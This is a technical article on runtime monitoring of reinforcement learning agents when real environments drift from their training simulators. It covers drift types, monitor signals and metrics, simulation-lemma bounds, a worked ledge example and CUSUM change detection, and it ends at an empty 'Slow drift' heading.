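# Runtime monitoring of reinforcement learning agents when the environment drifts away from the training simulator

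## Background: simulators, drift and monitors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to choose actions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then run it, unchanged, on a real machine or in a real building. The real system never matches the simulator exactly, and it keeps changing as parts wear and seasons change. In runtime monitoring, a second program runs beside the agent, checks for signs of such a change, and raises an alarm. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a paper on predicting the safety violations of trained agents, gives two reasons for monitoring: the policy may no longer be optimal or safe once the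 environment has changed, and monitoring helps engineers judge whether the agent needs further training.

### A cooling plant as a decision process

The standard mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. For example, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) writes out the whole process for two real sites where a plant chills water for the air conditioning of large buildings.

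The state of the cooling plant is a list of 50 sensor values, such as temperatures, water flow rates and whether a machine is on, which the plant records every five minutes. The action is a list of 12 settings, some target values and some on/off switches. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in the next five minutes. The transition dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ when the plant is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$. These probabilities depend on the machines, the physical surroundings, the building's heat load (sunshine, people, computers), and the building's management software, which can alter an unsafe action before it reaches the equipment. A change in any of these changes the dynamics, even if the agent stays the same.

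The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a unit of energy saved 100 steps (a little over eight hours) from now counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, of a unit saved now. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return if the agent starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. The expected return depends on the transition dynamics $P$, so a different policy may become optimal when $P$ changes.

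"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real sensor readings rarely satisfy this, and Luo and colleagues concede that their 50 values may not either. Quantities that no sensor records, such as the number of people in the building, still affect what happens next. When one of them changes, the dynamics the agent observes appear to change.

### Why engineers train in simulators and then stop training

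An untrained agent makes many bad choices before it makes good ones. On a real robot, these waste time and money and sometimes destroy the robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a simulator avoids the danger and can also run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, faster than real time. Buildings pose a milder form of the same problem, since an agent's experiments can make the occupants uncomfortable. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, researchers therefore usually train agents in building simulators such as EnergyPlus. The review also cites an earlier count in which only 11 per cent of reinforcement learning studies on building control had reached a real building. The agent for the cooling plants described above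 learned from operating records instead, partly because making a physical model of each building takes so much work.

The policy normally stays fixed after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it from backgammon and Go programs to controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. Keeping the policy fixed lets engineers test it at length, catalogue its failures and put bounds on its performance before anyone relies on it, whereas a policy that keeps changing may come to differ from the one they tested.

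Behdin and colleagues reject this case. They argue that a fixed policy degrades as the world changes until somebody retrains it, and then begins to degrade again. They would have agents keep learning wherever a trustworthy reward signal remains available after deployment. They acknowledge that this condition excludes many machines, and they recommend monitoring and a fallback policy even for agents that do keep learning. So the dispute is largely about what should happen after an alarm, and much less about whether to have a monitor.

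### The sim-to-real gap and drift

A fixed policy can perform poorly because of the sim-to-real gap or drift. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulator's dynamics and the real system's dynamics at deployment. Drift is a change in the real system's dynamics after deployment.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the gap (in their terms, the "reality gap") as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\big[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

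where $D$ is some measure of the distance between two probability distributions. In words: collect the states and actions that occur on the real system, compare for each what the simulator predicts with what really follows, and average the differences. Simulators misjudge friction and contact between surfaces, treat flexible parts as rigid, and commonly leave out the battery, whose falling voltage reduces the force that a motor can deliver. Engineers can look for a dynamics gap directly, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes, by sending the same sequence of commands to the simulator and to the hardware and comparing the responses.

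A monitor that uses the simulator as its baseline may raise an alarm on the first morning because the simulator already differs from the real environment. If the baseline is instead the first weeks of real operation, it includes that gap, and the monitor responds only to later changes. It therefore gives no warning if the policy was wrong from the start.

*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in a small office building that ran into both problems within a few weeks. The researchers fitted a simulator to measurements from the building, trained a cooling policy in it, and used the policy to control the building's cooling. The policy started cooling before the space reached its upper temperature limit. The measurements dated from before 15 January 2025, while students still occupied the building.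 By the time of the trial, heat lamps that gave off less heat had replaced the students, so the simulator predicted temperatures that were too high. This was a sim-to-real gap, since the building had changed before deployment. The researchers updated the simulator and retrained the policy on about a month of newer data. On 11 March, a day much warmer than any in that month, the new policy shut off the cooling while the space was above its target. A third version, trained in the updated simulator on all the historical data, kept the temperature close to the limit. The experiment covered only one building in one spring, but it shows that retraining on recent data alone can introduce a new error while fixing an old one.

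### Kinds of drift

Drift varies in how it unfolds over time and in which actions it affects. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for monitors, reproduces several kinds of drift in LunarLander, a simulated task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft using a main engine and two side engines.

Sudden drift happens in a single step. For example, an actuator (a motor, valve or engine that carries out commands) sticks and repeats one action whatever the policy outputs, or a robot picks up a load and its effective mass jumps. Mittag and colleagues imitate the jump by multiplying every change of state by a constant factor, $1 + 1.5\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a severity between 0 and 1. For gradual drift, such as when a joint stiffens or loses its lubricant, they use the same factor but raise it from 1 over 200 steps. The early data therefore hardly differ from normal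 data. In drift tied to one action, the factor applies only when the policy fires the main engine. Similarly, a spacecraft with a weak main engine would behave normally while it coasts or turns but wrongly whenever it brakes.

Seasonal drift recurs. A cooling plant faces different weather in July and January, and its load also follows daily and weekly cycles. Whether a season changes the dynamics depends on what the state contains. If the state includes the outdoor temperature, a hot day only takes the agent into states it has not encountered before. If it does not, the same readings and settings lead to different next readings, so the transition probabilities have changed. The policy can fail in either case, but a check on single readings can detect the drift only in the first.

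The agent can also cause the change. Behdin and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, where every match between a driver and a passenger moves the driver and so changes which matches are available next.

Faulty sensors are a related problem. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), an early set of tests for such monitors, distinguishes corrupted readings from changes in the physics, such as wind, gravity or engine power. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high does not change the building itself, but the policy responds to the false reading, and the building's temperature then follows a different course.

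### Harmful and benign drift

Drift is harmful when it lowers the policy's reward or raises its rate of safety violations, and benign otherwise. A replacement pump that settles a minute sooner changes the transition probabilities, but may not affect the energy bill or any room's temperature. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. The sim-to-real gap can also be benign, because a policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the differences.

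The size of a physical change is a poor predictor of how much it harms an agent's performance. When Danesh and Fern raised gravity by at most about 7 per cent for a simulated four-legged robot, its average reward fell by 41 per cent, from 3,297 to 1,955. When gravity changed by up to about 12 per cent for a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward fell by only 19 per cent.

Reward can also improve while safety worsens. The cooling plant's reward depends only on energy use, while comfort and equipment limits are separate constraints. A fault that left the building too warm but used less electricity would increase the reward.

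### The parts of a monitor

A monitor reads a signal from the running agent and turns it into a score, a number that should be higher when something is wrong. It compares the score with a threshold, which engineers usually set from data on normal operation, for example just above 99 per cent of normal scores. When the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which triggers a response.

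Four signals are in common use, and they differ in what the monitor needs to have access to.

- **Observations.** The monitor needs only the sensor readings and a stock of normal ones for comparison. It can miss a change that leaves every single reading plausible.
- **Transitions.** Here the monitor also needs the agent's actions, so that it can check whether each next state fits the state and action before it. It usually does this with a dynamics model, a learned predictor of the next state, which takes enough normal data to train.
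- **Reward.** This signal is the closest to what the operator cares about, but Müller and colleagues expect it to be missing in many deployments, because someone or something has to judge the outcome. It is also noisy: on a hot day energy use rises under any controller. To compare their agent fairly with the plant's ordinary rules, Luo and colleagues let the two alternate from day to day.
- **The agent's own value estimates.** The monitor needs the Q-values, which only some kinds of agent compute and which a manufacturer may not wish to expose. They come out of the same training as the policy, so in unfamiliar conditions both may be wrong together.

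Researchers classify monitors as white-box, grey-box or black-box by their access to the agent, but they define these classes differently. Zolfagharian and colleagues define a white-box monitor as one that needs the agent's architecture, weights, reward function and training data. Their grey-box monitor needs the agent's inputs, outputs and training data, and their black-box monitor needs only the inputs and outputs, in which they include Q-values. Müller and colleagues let a black-box monitor use states, actions and next states, but nothing from inside the agent.

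The response to an alarm may be a fallback controller, a handover to a person, an emergency stop or retraining. In the cooling plants, the management software could switch from the agent's recommendations back to its ordinary rules. The alarm rule should depend partly on how disruptive the response is. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that raises a drift alarm only when three statistical tests agree. A false alarm can make that system discard stored training data unnecessarily, while a short delay does little damage. For a robot about to hit someone, a false alarm would be preferable to a delay.

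### Measuring how well a monitor works

Suppose that a monitor on the cooling plant produces one score every five minutes, and that a valve sticks at step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | normal | stuck | stuck | stuck | stuck |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

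Detection delay is the time from the start of the change to the first alarm after it. With a threshold of 0.65, the alarm comes at step 9, a delay of two steps or ten minutes. The false-alarm rate, counted here as the share of normal steps with an alarm, is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 cuts the delay to zero but causes a false alarm at step 4, one of the six normal steps. At 288 readings a day, that rate would produce 48 false alarms daily, and the operators would soon ignore all alarms.

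AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal score exceeds a randomly chosen normal one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The table has four abnormal and six normal scores, which make 24 pairs. The abnormal score is higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is about 0.92. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, but the engineers may not have found it, and the alarm may still come too late.

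Published figures should be compared with care because studies calculate them differently. Danesh and Fern report false alarms as a fraction of normal time points, as in the example. Mittag and colleagues first choose a threshold that catches 95 per cent of abnormal scores, then report the fraction of normal scores that exceeds it. When a monitor never raises an alarm, they count the rest of the run as the delay, so a long average delay can mean late alarms or missing ones.

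### Why checking inputs is not enough

Researchers have worked longer on the simpler task of checking whether an input image resembles a classifier's training data. An agent is harder to monitor because its actions, unlike a classifier's outputs, affect what it observes next, so the policy helps produce the data that the monitor checks. Müller and colleagues describe a robot that runs into a shelf because somebody has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the robot, so the robot's own action turns a small change in its surroundings into a large one.

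This feedback also affects how researchers can test a monitor. They can imitate a noisy sensor by adding noise to a recording if they are only testing whether the noise is detectable. They cannot imitate a stuck engine by editing a recording, because the spacecraft would have followed a different path and the policy would have reacted to it. Mittag and colleagues therefore apply such faults while the simulation is running.

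Randomness makes drift even harder to detect. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) contrasts deterministic and random settings. When the policy and environment are both deterministic, an agent that starts visiting new states under an unchanged policy is good evidence that the dynamics have changed. With random transitions, a new state may just be an unlikely outcome, so the monitor has to gather evidence over many steps to distinguish drift from chance.

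## Theory: how much a change in dynamics can cost a fixed policy

The simulation lemma bounds the return that a fixed policy can lose when the transition dynamics change. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to determine how accurately a learning agent must estimate its environment before it can plan with the estimate. The lemma also applies to drift because it compares one policy in two Markov decision processes, which can be a simulator and a real plant, or the same plant before and after drift.

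### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh measured the difference between the two processes one transition probability at a time. The accuracy they required therefore became stricter as the number of states grew. Later versions compare whole next-state distributions, usually by their total variation distance,

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |P(s') - P'(s')|,$$

which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a valve used to open on command with probability 0.95 and now opens with probability 0.94, the distance is 0.01.

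Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and that in every state the old and new next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern statement using a distance twice as large as total variation. In the notation used here, it says that for any fixed policy $\pi$ and any state $s$,

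$$|V^\pi_{\text{new}}(s) - V^\pi_{\text{old}}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state, $V = r + \gamma P V$, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy. Subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} = \gamma (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}) V_{\text{new}} + \gamma P_{\text{old}} (V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}).$$

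The first term on the right is the effect of one step under the changed dynamics. All values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the expected value by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is the discounted gap at the next state, which cannot exceed the largest gap at any state. Writing $\Delta$ for that largest gap,

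$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, often called the effective horizon, appears twice because a wrong transition can affect all future return and can occur at any step. A reward error introduces the factor only once, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward errors as less serious.

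### What a one per cent change can do

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the highest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the lemma limits the loss to $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.01^2 = 99$. The bound therefore does not rule out a policy losing almost all of its return after a 1 per cent change in the dynamics, but Lobel and Parr showed that a loss that large cannot happen.

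The classic proof overestimates the loss because it adds a fresh error of $\varepsilon$ at every step, and these errors eventually add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the old and new state distributions overlap. After $t$ steps they still share at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ of their probability, and only the rest can earn a different return. Adding up over all steps gives a maximum loss of

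$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 49.7 in this case, or about half of the possible return.

The proof includes an example that reaches this limit. A machine earns 1 per step and never breaks down. After the drift, it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking down permanently, after which it earns nothing. Its expected return falls from 100 to 50.3. The loss depends heavily on whether the system can recover. If the machine instead restarts after one lost step, the same 1 per cent change lowers the return only to about 99.

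### The chance of a safety violation

Engineers often limit the probability of an accident as well as the average return. Zolfagharian and colleagues, for instance, call an episode unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. If the next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the probability of a violation within $H$ steps rises by at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H.$$

The old and new distributions over whole $H$-step paths share at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ of their probability, so the change in dynamics can raise the probability of an unsafe run by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$. For $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is about 63 percentage points.

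*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a bound of this kind for Markov chains, which applies here because a decision process with a fixed policy is a Markov chain. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an example that meets the bound exactly, so a tighter bound would require more information about the system. To guarantee from this bound alone that the risk over 100 steps rises by no more than 5 percentage points, engineers would have to know that $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0005.

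### A route beside a ledge

A small example shows how a policy can lose its safety and its optimality at different points. A robot repeatedly crosses a site. The short route has 10 steps beside a ledge, and at each step the robot falls with probability $p$. A step costs 1 and a fall costs 100. A safe route away from the ledge takes 20 steps and so costs 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, every crossing by the short route counts as 10 steps, even if the robot falls on the way. The expected cost of the short route is then

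$$10 + 100\,[1 - (1-p)^{10}].$$

The operator also sets a safety limit: the robot may fall on at most 5 per cent of crossings.

| Fall probability per step | Crossings with a fall | Cost of short route | Cheaper route | Short route within safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.0% | 12.0 | short | yes |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 14.9 | short | yes |
| 0.008 | 7.7% | 17.7 | short | no |
| 0.0105 | 10.0% | 20.0 | about equal | no |
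| 0.02 | 18.3% | 28.3 | safe | no |

Suppose engineers trained the policy with $p = 0.005$, so it takes the short route. Loose gravel then raises $p$ to 0.008. The short route still has the lower cost, so the policy is still optimal, but it now breaks the safety limit. Retraining with the same costs would produce the same policy, so the operator would have to impose the safe route or change the costs.

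The short route becomes unsafe at $p \approx 0.0051$ but has the lower cost until $p \approx 0.0105$, because a cost of 100 per fall is too low to reflect the operator's limit. Raising it to 200 would make the two points coincide, since a 5 per cent fall rate would then add exactly 10 to the cost of the short route. Alternatively, the operator can impose the limit as a constraint. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its return subject to a cap on its expected safety cost. Under this constraint, a robot that could not mix the two routes would switch at $p \approx 0.0051$.

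A policy can also stop being optimal without any harm to its reward or safety. Suppose the engineers had trained the robot with $p = 0.02$, so that it takes the safe route, and a new railing later lowers $p$ to 0.002. The robot still loses 20 in reward per crossing and never falls, so the drift is benign. Yet it would now lose only 12 on the short route, which would also meet the safety limit. A monitor that watches the robot's own transitions and rewards cannot detect that the short route has become better, because the robot never walks beside the ledge.

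When $p$ rises from 0.005 to 0.02, the value of the short-route policy drops by 13.4, leaving it 8.3 below the value of the safe route. Retraining can recover at most that 8.3. The simulation lemma bounds the change in a single policy's value. Lobel and Parr show that if a policy was optimal under the old dynamics, its shortfall against the new best policy is at most twice that bound. The shortfall accumulates with every crossing until somebody retrains the policy, and an increase from 5 to 18 falls per hundred crossings can take a while to detect.

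### Why the location of a change matters

Raising $p$ from 0.005 to 0.02 shifts 0.015 of the probability mass at each step beside the ledge. On the short route, the violation bound limits the resulting increase in the chance of a fall to 14.0 percentage points per crossing, and the actual increase is 13.4. On the safe route, the chance of a fall does not rise. The harm caused by the same change in dynamics therefore depends on which states the policy visits.

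An exact form of the simulation lemma makes the reason clear. In lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes it as an equation for action values. The version for state values is

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} = \gamma (I - \gamma P_{\text{old}})^{-1} (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}) V_{\text{new}}.$$

The inverse matrix contains the expected discounted number of visits to each state under the old dynamics. The equation multiplies these visits by how much the moved probability changes the expected value of the next state. If the policy never visits the changed states, the loss is zero. Kearns and Singh relied on the similar fact that a path within unchanged states has the same probability in both processes.

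The loss is also zero if the probability moves between equally valuable states. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the agent's observations badly but gets the value of every policy right. Aljalbout and colleagues likewise argue that successful transfer does not require copying the real dynamics exactly.

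The opposite case is more dangerous. Dann and colleagues warn that a learned simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition. Training can make this worse because an algorithm searching for high returns tends to find policies that exploit the simulator's errors. A low average error over old data is therefore weak evidence about a new policy. The 2022 survey includes a second version of the lemma for this situation, with an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

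Other bounds replace the largest change at any state with an average over the states the policy visits. Tangri and Calliess average over visits in the simulator and add a term for differences in the starting state. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a paper on training dialogue agents with simulated users, averages over visits in the real system.

The weighted bound can be much tighter than one based on the largest change. Suppose half the transition probability has moved in some states, but the policy spends only 1 per cent of its discounted time in them. The average change is then 0.005, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$ the weighted bound limits the loss to 49.5. The largest change is $\varepsilon = 0.5$, for which even Lobel and Parr's version of the bound allows a loss of 98.

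An average over real visits suits a runtime monitor because the running agent supplies the transitions needed to compute it. The direction of the error also matters. Tangri and Calliess point out that the sim-to-real gap reduces a policy's safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that it predicts a lower safety cost than the real system has.

### Recent bounds for sim-to-real transfer

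Total variation is a poor measure of change for many physical machines. If a robot arm always stopped at 10.0 cm and now always stops at 10.1 cm, the old and new distributions do not overlap. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, the maximum, and the simulation lemma gives no useful bound. Several recent papers instead use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For this arm, that distance is 0.1 cm.

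*IDEA* (2026), a paper on controlling several robots at once, derives a limit on the value gap from this distance. Suppose that moving the state by one centimetre changes its value by at most $L$, and that the change in dynamics shifts the next state by at most $w$ centimetres on average. The same kind of recursion as before limits the loss to $\gamma L w/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is useful when nearby states have similar values. Beside a ledge, moving one centimetre can make the robot fall, so $L$ is very large and the bound is again of little use.

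Engineers also need to estimate the distance between the simulated and real dynamics without knowing the real ones. *SPiDR* (2025) obtains an estimate from a set of simulators with randomly varied settings. It penalises the policy for going where the simulators' predictions vary widely, on the assumption that the real dynamics may be far from the simulated ones there. The resulting bound holds with high probability at each state and action, provided that the real dynamics are close enough to the simulated ones.

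*PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid robots in a mixture of simulators and proves that the mixture has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single simulator. The proof assumes most of this result, because it takes for granted that some mixture is closer to reality than every individual simulator. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) fits the range of simulator settings to recorded real data. Its upper bound on the policy's shortfall includes $4H^2$ times the total variation distance between the fitted and real dynamics, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. For a 100-step task with a maximum reward of 1 per step, this term exceeds the maximum possible return once the distance passes 0.0025.

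Another approach measures the gap state by state. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) trained a neural network to give, for each state and control input, an upper bound on the mismatch between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. They prove that the bound holds across the whole state space, including states without data, and demonstrate it on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives bounds that hold with a stated probability for systems with random behaviour. A monitor could use these bounds to decide how much mismatch is normal in each state, but they describe the system only as it was when the engineers collected the data.

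*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that the safety cost in the real environment is at most the permitted level plus a term proportional to the error in the estimated dynamics. The proof assumes the policy was safe in training under every possible setting, including the real one, so it does not cover drift outside the training range.

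Tangri and Calliess test a new policy without relying on the simulator's accuracy. They run a policy already known to be safe on the real system, then reweight its data according to how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. This gives an upper confidence limit on the new policy's safety cost before that policy acts on the real system, and the operator deploys it only if the limit is low enough. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more real data, but the guarantee is not weakened.

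Tangri and Calliess tried the test on three simulated tasks, each with a second, deliberately optimistic simulator for training. Over 20 training runs per task, the method stayed within its permitted 10 per cent chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. However, the guarantee assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed, and they leave changing dynamics to future work. A policy that passes the test may therefore become unsafe if the system later drifts.

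## Theory: how soon a change can be detected

When gravel spreads over the ledge path, the robot keeps using the short route until a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs time to distinguish a higher fall rate from bad luck. The theory of quickest change detection gives the shortest average delay that any monitor can achieve for a given rate of false alarms.

### CUSUM step by step

The theory grew out of factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that such a chart ignores all earlier measurements and can therefore be very slow to detect a small change. In 1954 Ewan Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, needs two probability distributions, $f_0$ for observations before the change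 and $f_1$ for observations after it. For each new observation $x_n$, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes the log-likelihood ratio $\ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}$, which is positive if the observation is more probable after the change than before it.
2. It adds this number to a running score and resets the score to zero if the result is negative.
3. It raises an alarm if the score has reached a threshold $b$.

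As a formula,

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Suppose the monitor on the ledge records only whether the robot falls at each step, and the engineers want to detect a rise in the fall probability from 0.005 to 0.02. A fall adds $\ln(0.02/0.005) = 1.39$ to the score, and a step without a fall subtracts 0.015, so about 91 steps without a fall cancel one fall. The robot falls on average once in 200 steps at the old rate, which keeps returning the score to zero, and once in 50 steps at the new rate, which makes the score climb.

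Without the reset, the score would drop to about −82 over 10,000 normal steps. After a change, it would need about 6,400 steps just to return to zero.

### The delay formula

After the change, the score rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions,

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

so it reaches the threshold after about $b/D$ steps. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that a threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ keeps the mean time to a false alarm at $\gamma$ steps or more. Together these give

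$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to invent things, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change adds $D$ nats of evidence on average (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural), and raising the alarm takes $\ln\gamma$ nats.

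Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can improve on this delay when false alarms are rare. He measured delay in the worst case, where the change comes at the worst moment and the observations before it help detection least. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of his work, reports that much of his early research on detecting changes came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) adds the condition that the threshold must make the false-alarm rate equal the permitted maximum.

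CUSUM thus limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. It will also eventually detect the change if the new distribution is the one the engineers assumed. The formula gives only the average delay, and detection in a single run can take much longer.

### Detecting the change at the ledge

Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 steps, or 10,000 crossings, so that $\ln\gamma = 11.5$. When the fall probability rises from 0.005 to 0.02,

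$$D = 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.005} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.995} \approx 0.0128,$$

and the average delay is about 900 steps. By then the robot has made 90 crossings and fallen 18 times, compared with four or five falls at the old rate.

Tolerating more false alarms shortens the delay only modestly, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. Allowing a hundred times as many, or one per 1,000 steps, still leaves a delay of about 540 steps. A more informative signal shortens the delay far more. Suppose the robot also records skids, and the gravel raises their frequency from 5 to 20 per cent of steps. The divergence is then about 0.14, eleven times as large as before. At the original false-alarm rate, the alarm comes after about 82 steps and fewer than two falls.

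| Event counted | Probability per step, before and after | Evidence per step (nats) | Average delay (steps) | Falls before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.005 → 0.02 | 0.0128 | 900 | 18 |
| Falls | 0.005 → 0.008 | 0.00076 | 15,000 | 120 |
| Skids | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.14 | 82 | 1.6 |

The middle row shows the milder change from the previous section, which already pushed falls above the operator's safety limit of 5 per cent of crossings. Even a monitor designed for exactly this change would need about 1,500 crossings to detect it. An operator who relies on counting accidents may therefore exceed the limit for a long time without knowing it.

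### When the new distribution is unknown

Engineers rarely know in advance how a system will change. If they tune CUSUM to detect a fall probability of 0.02 and the probability rises only to 0.008, the robot falls on average once every 125 steps. Since 91 steps without a fall cancel the effect of one fall on the score, the score still tends to return to zero, and only an unusual cluster of falls will raise an alarm.

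Lorden's generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the new distribution from the data. At every step, it finds the distribution that best fits the observations since each possible time of change, and uses these fits to compute the score. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a broad family of distributions, as false alarms become rarer, the test's detection delay approaches that of a CUSUM given the new distribution. The original test requires storing and reanalysing past data, but Tze Leung Lai later developed versions that need only a window of recent observations.

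A simpler alternative is to tune CUSUM for the hardest change the operator wants to detect. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) develops this approach and warns that it generally performs worse than a test designed for the true distributions. At the ledge, a CUSUM tuned for 0.008 would take about 1,800 steps to detect a jump to 0.02, twice as long as one tuned for 0.02. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the robust test can still beat Lorden's when the limit on false alarms is moderate.

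The old distribution may also be uncertain. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it reasonable to treat it as known if changes are rare enough for engineers to measure it first. Rare events take many steps to measure. For example, estimating a fall probability of 0.005 to within about 10 per cent requires roughly 100 falls, or 20,000 steps. A simulator could produce these falls safely, but its fall rate may be wrong.

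### Correlated data

Basic CUSUM treats observations as independent. Successive sensor readings usually resemble each other, so the monitor may count the same evidence several times. In the extreme case where the system records every reading twice, the score moves twice as fast. A threshold intended to allow one false alarm per 100,000 readings then guarantees only a limit of about one per 630.

Lai's extension of the theory deals with this by computing the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones. The delay becomes $\ln\gamma / I$, where $I$ is the long-run average evidence per step. For an agent with a fixed policy $\pi$ in a Markov decision process, the monitor would compare transition probabilities, which gives

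$$I = \sum_s d(s)\, D\big(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s,\pi(s))\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s,\pi(s))\big),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ after the change. The monitor therefore needs a good model of the old dynamics. The delay also depends on where the policy goes. If the robot spent only a tenth of its steps beside the ledge, detection would take 9,000 steps instead of 900, but it would still fall about 18 times before the alarm.

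### Slow drift

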